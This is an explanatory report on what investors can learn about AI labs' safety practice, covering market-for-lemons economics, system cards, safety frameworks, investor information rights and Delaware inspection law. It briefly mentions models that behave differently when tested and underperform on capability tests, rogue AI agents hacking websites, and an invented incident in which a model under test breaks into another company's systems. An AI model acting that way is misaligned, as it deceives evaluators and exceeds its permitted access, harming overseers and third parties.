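# What investors can find out about safety practice at AI labs

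## What investors would need to know about an AI lab's safety

AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The best-known labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Their models write software, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks on computers by themselves. The models can also do harm, for example if a criminal uses one to break into a bank's network or if one goes wrong while working unattended. Safety work means finding such dangers before releasing a model and limiting them afterwards.

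Outsiders cannot see most of an AI lab's safety work. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one side of a deal knows something important that the other cannot observe. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advice from more than 30 countries and international bodies, treats this asymmetry as one of the main obstacles to managing AI risk. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, but they leave much of this unpublished. Outsiders cannot easily find it out for themselves, since repeating the training of a leading model would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

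Bengio and colleagues have governments in mind, but an investor is in much the same position, with money at stake. An investor may also have some leverage, because labs need a great deal of capital. *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI loses billions of dollars a month and depends on a constant inflow of new money.

### Why safety bears on an investor's money

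The most obvious way poor safety could hurt investors is by causing an accident. After a serious one, customers may leave, victims may sue and governments may restrict what the lab can sell. No one knows how large the legal bill would be. Bengio and colleagues point out that a harm can be hard to trace to a particular design choice, and that responsibility is spread over the developer, the firms that build on the model and the people who use it.

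Safety can also cost investors money when nothing has gone wrong, because a lab may decide to hold a model back. Kitson reports that OpenAI forecasts revenue of $105 billion in 2027, up from $35 billion in 2026. Keeping a flagship model in testing for half a year would cut into that revenue. Some labs have told investors plainly that profit will not always come first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against a stated public purpose. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has defended his company's unusual structure on similar grounds, arguing that OpenAI has to stay free to act in ways that may not clearly serve its owners (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

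Many of the possible harms, though, would fall on people who neither bought the model nor own any of the lab. Bengio and colleagues observe that a company has less reason to spend money preventing damage that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a lab that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. An investor's financial interest in safety therefore covers only the harm that costs the company money. A pension fund with holdings across the whole economy has a broader interest, because a few models now underpin services in healthcare, finance and education, and a single flaw could hurt many of the fund's other companies at once.

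### Who funds the labs

The first investors to consider are founders and staff. Founders often hold control as well as wealth. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. A company organised by the seven co-founders owns this share. Staff usually receive shares as part of their pay, and many of them see the safety work, or the lack of it, first-hand.

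One of the two kinds of outside investor is the financial investor, who invests for the return. Venture funds, which buy into young companies, are the classic example. At least four were in line to make ten times their investment in Anthropic or more, according to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go*. Endowments and foundations invest in such funds, so a university may indirectly own a small share of a lab. Sovereign funds, which invest on behalf of a state, are also financial investors, and Gulf money has become prominent. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, reported in October that investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue were to invest up to $30 billion in OpenAI.

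A strategic investor also does business with the lab, for example by selling it computing power. Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic at its listing and Google 13.4%, according to calculations from the final prospectus in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). None of those shares carries a vote. Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, which make chips or rent out computing power, joined Google in buying another $26 billion of stock at the offer price. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $121 billion with Google over the coming years, and about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud companies' marketplaces. Its filing describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".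 When a strategic investor hears of a safety problem, it has to consider its business with the lab as well as the share price, and it may hear of the problem sooner than a fund would.

The last group is public shareholders, from index funds to people with a brokerage app. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its offering for individual investors, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. That is as much as $16 billion of stock for people who are unlikely to meet anyone from the company.

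### Six kinds of safety information

The list below gives six things any of these investors would want to know. Labs divide the work differently, so the right-hand column is only a rough guide to where to look.

| Kind of information | What it consists of | Who in the lab holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Scores and records from tests for dangerous abilities, including tests of unreleased models | Evaluation teams and red teams (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses); executives see summaries |
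| Safeguards and their failures | How well refusals, filters and monitoring work, and which tricks get past them | The engineers who build the safeguards and the staff who watch for misuse |
| Security breaches | Theft of, or unauthorised access to, the lab's models, code or customer data | The security team and the lawyers |
| Safety incidents and near misses | Events in which a model, or a failure to secure it, caused harm or came close to doing so | Whoever was running the model, then safety staff and lawyers |
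| Staff and budget for safety | Headcount, departures, and the share of computing power that safety research gets | Finance and the heads of research |
| Internal disagreement about release decisions | Objections raised before a launch, and what became of them | The people who objected and the executives who overruled or heeded them; sometimes the board |

Nobody in the lab necessarily has all six. A finance chief who assures an investor that there have been no serious incidents may be sincere but not have heard about last month's near miss.

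The six also differ in how often they become public. Test results are the most public, since labs now routinely publish some of them. On safeguards, Bengio and colleagues found that developers vary widely in how much they share, and they name the lack of incident reporting as one reason nobody can say how well current practices reduce risk. Disagreement about releases is probably the hardest to observe. There is no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before the model is released, so outsiders mostly learn of a dispute when somebody quits over it. Ma reported, for example, that in September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused both it and OpenAI, a former employer, of acting irresponsibly. An investor can learn from such a resignation that a dispute exists, but not much about who was right.

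Even full disclosure would leave investors with gaps, because the labs' own knowledge is patchy. Some models can distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in the two, and in experiments some have underperformed on tests of their abilities. A red team's failure to find problems does not prove there are none, particularly if the team had little time or limited access. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as the originals on standard benchmarks. Investors would therefore need to know how reliable a lab's tests are, as well as the results.

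### System cards and safety frameworks

Two kinds of document carry most of what labs publish of their own accord.

A system card is the report a lab publishes with a model, describing its abilities, tests and safeguards. It usually covers how the lab trained the model, what pre-release tests found and the model's known limits. It is the natural place for an investor to start, and it can be long and candid, but the lab writes it and chooses what to include. It also normally describes the model only as it was on release day. The leading companies have more capable systems in-house than any they sell, so a lab's riskiest model may not have a card yet.

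A safety framework is a lab's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do at given risk levels. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Most frameworks are built around if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, the lab will add specified security and monitoring before release. These rules have had some effect. In 2025, several developers announced either that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold or that it had set off an early warning, and they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

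An investor who compared AI labs' safety frameworks by their risk labels alone would be misled, because the same label can mean different things at different labs. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues summarised in February 2026, OpenAI's rules allowed a model with "High" capability to go ahead with safeguards and security controls in place, while "Critical" meant halting development until the protections met a stricter standard. Meta used the same two labels, but it would not release a model rated "High". xAI set its thresholds by scores on public benchmarks.

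Investors can easily read labs' frameworks, but there is little evidence of whether labs follow them. Most of the frameworks are recent, and no standard outside audit of compliance existed when Bengio and colleagues wrote. They cite a study that found AI companies had kept some of their earlier voluntary commitments much better than others.

### Who owns each lab in December 2026

Investors can find out far more about a lab if it is listed, with shares that trade on a stock exchange, because listed companies have to publish much more than private ones.

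Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after the largest initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) in history, raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed that day about 17% above the offering price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Buyers got a prospectus and the right to regular reports, but little say in how the company is run. Besides the founders' 50.1%, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the board.

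OpenAI is still private. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), it now expects to list in the first half of 2027 and has not yet completed a funding round of up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion in September. Kitson, citing the *Financial Times*, expects SoftBank and Sequoia to take part in the current round.

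OpenAI's reasons for putting off its listing are less clear. In June the *New York Times* reported that the company was leaning towards 2027, and that a top consideration was the SpaceX listing, after which shares jumped and then tumbled. In September, as Ma recounts, Altman gave safety as the reason and told *Fortune* that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Kitson attributes the delay to pressure from Anthropic's flotation, but that cannot fully explain it, because Altman had ruled out 2026 two months before Anthropic's shares began trading. All three motives may have played a part, and an outside investor cannot tell how much safety mattered in the decision.

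The other two labs are part of larger companies. xAI belongs to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which went public in June 2026. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent, which has been public for much longer. Investors can't buy shares in either lab alone, and a safety problem that would dominate a stand-alone lab's accounts may barely show in the results of such a large group. Alphabet's shareholders also own part of Anthropic through Google's stake, so they have an interest in the safety of two competing labs.

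### An example incident

An invented case helps to compare the ways an investor might learn about safety. While a lab is testing a new model in private, the model gets into an outside company's computer system. No one is hurt, and the lab fixes the fault within a week.

The invented case is less far-fetched than it would have been a few years ago. Ma mentions a series of incidents in 2026 in which groups of rogue AI agents hacked websites, including Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. The invented incident is deliberately milder, because newspapers would report a disaster whatever the rules were. Here the lab could plausibly say nothing, and many people there might sincerely think the matter was closed.

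An investor would still have good reason to want to know about the incident. Records of the test would show what the model did and how long it took anyone to notice. The barrier that should have kept the model inside the test failed, and the same weakness might exist elsewhere in the lab. The team may have been understaffed. Someone may also have argued for telling the other company immediately, or for delaying the model's release, and been overruled.

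The sources of information discussed below include investment contracts, stock-market filings, transparency laws, scorecards and audits. The test for each is whether an investor who relied on it would hear of this incident early enough, and in enough detail, to act.

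## Why safety that cannot be checked is hard for a market to price

If investors cannot tell a careful lab from a careless one, a sensible investor would offer about the same price for shares in either, close to the value of an average lab. "The Market for 'Lemons'" (Akerlof, 1970) showed that this kind of pricing can drive the better sellers out of a market.

### The lemons argument

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, took used cars as an example of a market where buyers cannot check quality. Someone who has driven a car for a year has a good idea whether it is sound or a lemon (a bad car). Buyers cannot tell, so sound cars and lemons sell at the same price. Owners of sound cars find that price too low and keep them, so most of the cars on sale are lemons.

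The same could happen with AI labs. Suppose investors would pay 100 for a stake in a careful lab and 70 for the same stake in a careless one, which they expect to lose more money to accidents, lawsuits and bans. Half the labs are careful and half are careless, but investors do not know which are which, so they offer 85 for a stake in any lab. A careful lab needs 90 to cover its safety spending. At 85 it either leaves the market or stops spending on safety. Once investors realise that only careless labs remain, they offer 70.

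The investors pay 70 for something worth 70, so nobody has cheated them. But a careful lab would have sold them a stake worth 100 for 90, and the loss is that this sale never happens. Akerlof made the same point about dishonest traders, who do damage by driving honest ones out of business as well as by overcharging their own customers.

The outcome depends on the mix of labs. If two-thirds of them were careful, the average would be exactly 90 and the careful labs would stay. A market that seems healthy can therefore fail when investors lose some confidence. Investors who thought 70% of labs were careful would pay 91. If a scandal at one lab cut their estimate to 60%, the price would fall to 88, and uninvolved careful labs could no longer cover their costs. Labs also have little reason to improve. If one lab out of ten went from careless to careful, the average would rise by only 3, and its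 nine rivals would benefit as much as it did.

With many grades of quality, trade can stop altogether. In Akerlof's second example, the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and buyers value every car at one and a half times what its owner does, so every car ought to be sold. But at any given price, only owners who value their cars at less than that price will sell. The average car on offer is therefore worth half the price to its owner and three-quarters of the price to a buyer, so buyers refuse at every price.

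The argument applies less strongly to AI labs than to used cars, because there are few leading labs, investors know them by name, and the labs raise money repeatedly. Akerlof listed brand names among the remedies because a disappointed customer can punish a brand by buying less of it next time. Investors can likewise put less money into a lab at its next funding round, provided they find out that something went wrong. An audit they trusted would let them pay 100 and 70 instead of 85, less the cost of the audit.

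Real people also respond to hidden quality less accurately than Akerlof's buyers. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. In each round, they could hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Participants who knew nothing about the individual systems used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. They learned only slightly from experience. Showing participants each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. Professional investors may be better at this than participants choosing a tool, but the experiment suggests that careless sellers can keep more business than the theory predicts, and that even partial information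 helps.

### Whether AI safety is a credence good

An investor in an AI lab may never find out whether the lab was careful, whereas the buyer of a used car finds out within months whether it is defective.

Economists classify goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods. A buyer can inspect a search good, such as clothes, before paying, but has to buy and use an experience good, such as wine, to judge its quality (both examples are from Dulleck and Kerschbamer, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them.

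Car repairs and medical treatment are the usual examples of credence goods. A patient may feel better after an operation without knowing whether it was necessary. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Investors have a similar problem with safety testing. If a lab tests a model for two weeks and nothing goes wrong after release, they cannot tell whether two weeks was enough or the lab was lucky.

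Some aspects of AI safety are easier to judge than the risk of rare, serious failures. Anyone can read a safety framework before investing. Customers soon notice everyday faults, such as a chatbot that gives bad advice or an agent that deletes the wrong files, so in this respect safety is an experience good, meaning one whose quality buyers learn by using it.

A clean record tells investors only a little about how careful a lab is. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) notes that a period without failure is good news about a system whose failure rate is unknown. How good the news is depends on how often failures happen. Suppose a careful lab has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has a 5% chance. An investor who starts at 50% and sees three years without an accident should raise the probability that the lab is careful to 53%. In the lemons example, that would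 raise the price from 85 to about 86. It would take 17 clean years to reach the 90 that a careful lab needs, and by then the lab would be selling different models. An accident in the first year would be far more informative, cutting the probability to 17% and the price to 75.

Near misses are more common than accidents, so investors could learn more from them. Suppose a careful lab had a 20% chance each year of something like the example incident, in which a model under test gets into another company's computers, and a careless lab had a 60% chance. A single year without one would then raise the price to 90. But when a lab reports nothing, outsiders do not know whether nothing happened. Counting reports would not reliably show which lab is careful either, because a careful lab looks harder for incidents and may find more of them.

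For the worst risks, AI safety is therefore a credence good, although an accident can reveal a good deal afterwards. Markets for credence goods can work, but Dulleck and Kerschbamer's survey found that every model of such markets assumed at least one of two protections. One is that the customer can verify what the expert did, like a driver who asks to see the replaced part. The other is liability, which makes the expert answerable if the problem remains. Investors in AI labs cannot count on liability. As Bengio and colleagues observed, it can be hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and any compensation the lab paid would come from its shareholders' money. It is therefore more important that investors can check the lab's work.

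### Effort after the money is in

A lab that was careful when it raised money may not stay careful. It could move engineers from security to product work a month later, or shorten its tests to catch up with a rival. Economists treat this hidden effort as a separate problem from hidden quality, because it arises after the deal. Checking a lab thoroughly before investing addresses hidden quality but does little about later changes. If the barrier in the example incident failed because the lab had cut its security team after the funding round, no inspection before the round would have revealed the cut.

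Milgrom sets out Bengt Holmström's standard analysis, in which an investor hires someone to run a venture and can see the profit but not the effort. The profit also depends on luck. If the investor could see effort and did not mind risk, the two could agree on a fixed fee for a stated amount of work. Because the investor cannot see effort, pay has to depend on results. Milgrom shows that pay should rise with profit only if a higher profit is evidence of more effort.

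In Milgrom's counterexample, luck adds either 0 or 1 to profit and effort adds anything up to 0.9. A profit of 1.0 can only come from good luck and no effort, while a profit of 0.1 can only come from bad luck and a little effort, so the best contract may well pay less for the larger profit. Similarly, an AI lab that skips three months of testing could release its model sooner and earn more that year, unless there is an accident. Strong revenue could then be weak evidence of *less* care, but pay in shares still rewards that revenue. Founders and staff who own shares have a reason to fear a disaster, but they may have sold their shares before one happens.

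### When silence counts as bad news

A careful lab need not accept the average price if it can show investors that it is careful. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News: Representation Theorems and Applications* (1981) both prove that, under certain conditions, sellers will tell buyers everything relevant even if no law requires it.

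In Grossman's example, a seller offers closed boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller can leave a box unlabelled or label it vaguely, but cannot lie. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. For the same reason, the buyer should conclude that an unlabelled box is empty.

In a hypothetical market of four labs worth 100, 90, 80 and 70, investors who cannot tell them apart offer 85 for each. The best lab publishes proof of its quality and gets 100. The other three are worth 80 on average, so the lab worth 90 publishes too. That leaves an average of 75, and the lab worth 80 does the same. The last lab has nothing to gain by publishing, and investors can infer from its silence that it is worth 70. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI labs, investors would need no disclosure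 law beyond a ban on lying.

Unravelling requires statements that outsiders can verify. Anyone with a scale can check a diamond's weight, but, as Grossman points out, nobody can easily check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Many statements about AI safety fall somewhere in between. A lab might report that its safeguards stopped 95% of attacks, but investors learn little from that figure unless they know who the attackers were and how long they tried. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or enough detail to rule out that a company softened or withheld bad results.

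Disclosure also has to be affordable. Grossman imagines a doctor who would have to put a patient through four years of medical school to explain a contribution to ulcer research. Brundage and colleagues see a similar obstacle at AI labs, where many of the relevant details are confidential and take an expert to interpret. In the lemons example, investors would pay 100 for a careful lab that needs 90, which leaves the lab 10 to spend on proof. If proving that it was careful cost 12, being careful would be unprofitable, even though investors would believe the proof.

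For the example incident, the most important condition is that investors know the information exists. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom's can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Investors in an AI lab often don't know whether there is anything to report. Suppose one of ten labs had such an incident last year and didn't disclose it. All ten would be silent, and investors would have no reason to suspect one more than another.

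Investors can more easily notice when a lab withholds routine test results. If a lab published biological-weapons test results for three models and left them out for the fourth, investors would see the omission and should assume the worst. This may be partly why labs publish more about their tests than about their incidents or internal disputes.

Even a lab willing to publish can choose what to emphasise. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's data, and finds that the seller will report the most favourable items. The buyer should then assume that everything left out is no better than the worst item reported. An investor who gets a summary of ten test results out of two hundred should assume the same about the other 190.

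Evidence from other markets suggests that buyers are not always so sceptical. In research on food labels reviewed by Erlei and colleagues, makers of healthier products tended to label them voluntarily, while makers of less healthy ones often did not. When labels became compulsory, shoppers changed what they bought. They would have had little reason to do so if they had already taken a missing label as a sign of a less healthy product.

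### Signals that a careless lab would not copy

A lab that cannot prove it is careful may still be able to signal its care by doing something that a careless lab would find too expensive. Michael Spence applied this idea to education in 1973. As Milgrom summarises Spence's account, talented workers use higher education to signal their talent to employers. The signal works if education is easier for talented people, so that others do not find it worth copying.

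With the prices in the lemons example, a careless AI lab would gain 30 by passing for a careful one, because its price would rise from 70 to 100. A careful lab has 10 to spend on a signal that it is careful. The signal therefore works if it costs a careless lab more than 30 and a careful lab less than 10.

Few of the obvious signals of safety are much harder for a careless lab to send than for a careful one. Any lab can easily write a safety framework. Delaying a flagship model for six months is expensive for every lab, and a careful one may not be able to afford it. Giving outside testers wide access is more promising, because their findings might embarrass a lab with little to hide but could damage the valuation of one with a lot to hide. Hiring well-known safety researchers might also work to some extent, since they are more likely to resign in public from a careless lab.

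Investors would still have to learn which signals correlate with safety. Grossman notes that when companies signal quality through warranties, buyers need to know how warranties and quality are statistically related. Buyers can learn this for washing machines, which break down often. But there are so few leading labs and so few serious accidents that nobody has the data to tell whether labs that admit outside testers are safer.

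When quality is too costly to prove, Grossman's solution is for the seller to offer a guarantee against a breakdown that everyone can observe. For example, a lawyer who charges $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss does not have to explain a long record of past cases. The idea is hard to apply to shares. If a lab promised to compensate its investors after an accident, it would be paying them with money they already partly owned, and a bad enough accident could leave it with no money. Founders could more convincingly promise to give up some of their own shares after an accident, but that promise would cover only accidents that investors heard about.

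### Customers who pay for safer models

Perhaps investors do not need to judge safety themselves, because customers already pay for it. A bank does not want its chatbot to insult clients or give them false legal advice, so it should be willing to pay more for a safer model. Safety would then show up in the lab's revenue, which investors can see.

Tsoy (2026) works this out mathematically in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. One AI company, the provider, sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies. The model lowers the agencies' costs, but it sometimes makes mistakes that damage their reputation or bring fines. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much safety training to add, and competes for travellers. More training makes these mistakes rarer, but each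 further round helps less than the one before.

In the main version of the model, the agencies bear all the costs of accidents. The provider still has an incentive to invest in safety because the agencies will pay more for a safer AI model. This incentive grows with the number of agencies, since the same training benefits all of them. With enough customers, the provider may invest so much in safety that the agencies add no investment of their own. Making the provider liable for part of the existing costs would not change anyone's investment, because the provider would recover the money through higher fees.

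But customers' demand does not always produce enough safety. The provider and each agency bargain over the gains from a safer model, so the provider gets only part of them. Suppose $1 million of extra training would save each of ten agencies $150,000 of safety work. The total saving is $1.5 million, so the training is worth doing. But if the provider got only half of this, it would earn $750,000, which is less than the training costs, and it would decide not to do the training. The agencies would be better off if they split the cost of the training, but they don't do this when each negotiates separately.

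Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, since each hopes to gain an advantage over the others. But it also reduces their profits, and in some cases total safety investment falls.

Tsoy's model is a good reason to expect some safety even without help from investors. It does not solve Akerlof's problem, though, because it assumes that the agencies know how much the provider has invested in safety when they negotiate. Buyers may come close to knowing this for everyday errors, which they can count. But even well-informed buyers may not fully reward quality. When Erlei and colleagues told participants everything about the available systems, they delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time.

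Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training. Customers have little reason to pay for preventing harm to other people, and they cannot pay for precautions they know nothing about. Strong sales to demanding business customers give an investor some evidence that a model seldom gives bad advice, but almost none about whether the next model could break out of a private test.

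## What an investment contract entitles an investor to see

Investors in a private company cannot count on stock-exchange rules to keep them informed, so they bargain for information rights, which are contractual or legal rights to receive documents from a company or inspect its records. In venture deals, these rights usually appear in an investors' rights agreement. Each AI lab negotiates its own, but American lawyers commonly start from the model deal documents published by the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body for US venture funds. The NVCA's model *Investors' Rights Agreement*, last updated in October 2025, is a good guide to what an investor gets without asking for anything unusual.

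### What the model agreement covers

Section 3 of the model agreement begins with financial statements, which the company sends only to major investors. The parties choose a number of shares, and major investors are those that hold more. A footnote advises setting this number high enough to spare the company burdensome disclosure but low enough to include investors who need the information.

A major investor gets annual accounts within 180 days of the end of the year and unaudited quarterly accounts within 45 days of the end of the quarter. Each quarter the company also sends a count of its shares and options, so that investors can work out what percentage they own. The parties can add monthly accounts. Major investors also get the annual budget once the board has approved it. The budget only has to include monthly balance sheets, income statements and cash flows, so a lab could put all its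 research spending on one line without showing the safety team's funding separately.

Major investors may also visit the company, examine its records and discuss its affairs with its officers, during business hours and at their own expense. This looks like the most useful right in the agreement, because an investor could ask the chief executive whether a model had ever broken out of a test. It has two large limits. The company does not have to create new information, so an investor can get a list of the year's incidents only if the lab already keeps one. The company may also withhold anything it "reasonably and in good faith considers to be a trade secret or confidential information", and nearly every unpublished safety record is confidential in the ordinary sense. An investor could reply that the exception cannot be that broad, since another clause requires investors to protect the confidential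 information they receive. But the investor would have to argue this before a judge or an arbitrator without having seen the documents.

Under the confidentiality clause, investors may use what they learn only to monitor their investment or make decisions about it. They may share it with lawyers and consultants, so a fund could hire an expert to read a test report. They could not warn the public, or a company whose computers a lab's model had entered, unless the law required them to.

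Foreign investors may see less, because an optional clause bars them from receiving certain non-public technical information, as defined in the US law on screening foreign investment. The drafters say in a footnote that the limits of this category may be unclear, and that it may be simpler to give such investors only financial information. A lab that raises money from a Gulf state could therefore have a legal reason to send that state its accounts but not its test results.

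All these rights end just before the company lists its shares. After that, the drafters explain, the company can tell investors only what it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The company may also stop sending accounts 30 to 60 days before it expects to file for the offering, if it reasonably concludes that SEC rules require this.

Nothing in the NVCA model agreement obliges a company to report a safety test, a safety incident or a dispute about a release. The closest provision is an optional cybersecurity clause, which requires the company to make commercially reasonable efforts to assess threats, restrict access to sensitive data and train its staff, but not to tell investors about a breach. An annex lists policies for the board to adopt, such as a code of conduct and rules on managing cash, but none deals with AI safety. Another optional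 clause is stricter about bribery and gives venture lawyers a template for a duty to report bad news. It requires the company to promptly notify investors of any enforcement action and answer their questions about its compliance with anti-corruption law.

Anthropic's investors' rights agreement is now public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists it among the 33 exhibits to the October registration statement. The main points to compare with the model agreement are the share threshold, the breadth of the confidentiality exception and any mention of incidents. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial agreements, citing a rule that lets a company omit terms that it treats as confidential and that are not material, meaning not important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decision. If Anthropic's investors' rights agreement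 follows the model, its private investors lost their information rights when the company listed in November. OpenAI's investors still depend on theirs, but OpenAI, as a private company, does not have to file its agreement.

### What observers and directors learn

A larger investor may negotiate the right to send a board observer, who attends board meetings without a vote. In the NVCA model, the observer gets the same notices, minutes and papers as the directors. But the company may withhold papers or ask the observer to leave if the observer's access would likely reveal trade secrets or highly confidential information, put the company at a competitive disadvantage, or endanger legal privilege (the protection that keeps a company's talks with its lawyers out of court). It may do the same for items on which the investor has a conflict of interest. A board discussing an AI model's break-in at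 another company would probably want a lawyer's advice, so an observer could easily miss that discussion. An observer who had to leave would at least know that something sensitive was on the agenda.

A director has much stronger rights. The Delaware Code lets a director of a company incorporated in that state examine the company's books and "other corporate records" for any purpose reasonably related to the job. If the company objects, it has to prove that the purpose is improper. A director of a Delaware lab could therefore ask for raw test logs or the security team's list of incidents.

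Directors cannot freely pass on what they find, because their duties to the company generally include keeping its secrets. The NVCA model leaves those duties intact even for a director who works for an investment fund. Such a director may be allowed to brief colleagues at the fund, if the company has agreed, but not other investors. A director can still act on bad news without repeating it, for example by pressing management to fix a fault or disclose it. Investors may benefit more from a director who asks good questions than from a right to documents.

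Investors cannot always choose a director. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders together control every seat on the board, so outside shareholders cannot elect anyone against their wishes. Directors also depend on staff to tell them about problems. If engineers fixed the fault in the example incident within a week and told nobody senior, a director would have no particular reason to ask about it.

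### The legal right that investors sign away

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law also gives every stockholder, however small their stake, a right to inspect certain company records. Many American companies, including Anthropic, are Delaware corporations.

To use Section 220, a stockholder sends the company a written demand under oath, describing the records wanted and a proper purpose for seeing them. A proper purpose is one reasonably related to the person's interest as a stockholder. If the company refuses, or does not reply within five business days, the stockholder can go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court. In a case about a demand from November 2025, the court accepted valuing one's shares and investigating possible mismanagement as proper purposes, and both would suit an investor worried about safety.

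An investor who demands a company's records to investigate wrongdoing needs a credible basis for suspecting it. A Delaware Supreme Court decision of March 2026 addresses when press reports, often based on confidential sources, can help provide that basis, according to McCarter & English's *A New Playbook for Books and Records Demands*. The court also ruled 3–2 that, in exceptional circumstances, judges may consider evidence that emerges after the demand, according to Rosenello and Brown's *The Delaware Supreme Court Issues a 3-2 Split Decision*. A newspaper story about a lab's rogue model might therefore help an investor get access to the lab's records, but an incident that nobody leaked would not.

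Stockholders could see more before March 2025, when the Delaware legislature restricted their inspection right to a fixed list of records. Courts had let them inspect emails when formal board documents were not enough, according to the law firm Perkins Coie (2025). *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports that some inspections grew almost as extensive as the exchange of evidence in a lawsuit. Opponents challenged the legislation, but the state's Supreme Court upheld it in February 2026, according to *Del. Supreme Court OKs Disputed Corporate Law Rework* (Montgomery, 2026).

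The most useful items on the list for judging safety are the minutes of the board and its committees, and the materials they received "in connection with actions taken". The list does not include test logs, incident reports or staff messages. If a lab's safety team sent the board a presentation purely for information, and the board took no action, the company could argue that the presentation is not on the list either. The company may also black out passages not specifically related to the stockholder's purpose.

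Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025) describes two ways a stockholder can get more records. If the company lacks certain records, such as minutes, the court may order it to produce their functional equivalent, so a board cannot avoid disclosure simply by not keeping them. The court may also order other specific records if the stockholder shows a compelling need for them and, under the Delaware Code, proves by clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary and essential to the stockholder's purpose. That is hard to prove without knowing what the records contain.

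The first decision under the new rules, *Moran v. Unation*, came in December 2025, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Interprets Senate Bill 21’s Amended Books and Records*. It is a weak guide to contested cases because the company never appeared in court and lost by default, but it does illustrate that a large stake does not guarantee access. A&O Shearman's *Court Of Chancery Issues First Decision Interpreting Amended Section 220* describes the plaintiff as Unation's former chief executive and largest stockholder, who alleged that the company had withheld its financial and governance information from him.

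Many venture investors have agreed, under the NVCA model forms, not to use Section 220 until the company goes public. Delaware Lawyer (2022) traces this waiver to a 2020 amendment of the forms. The drafters justify it by saying that major investors have contractual rights instead, while smaller investors can ask once a quarter for a count of the company's shares. This is a poor trade for smaller investors who want safety information, because a share count doesn't replace access to board minutes.

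The waiver also covers similar rights under other laws. California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, lets stockholders inspect the records of companies based there even if they are incorporated elsewhere. Daniel Grove, a stockholder in the e-cigarette maker Juul, invoked the California right. Juul then sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery, arguing that Grove had waived his inspection rights and that only Delaware law applied.

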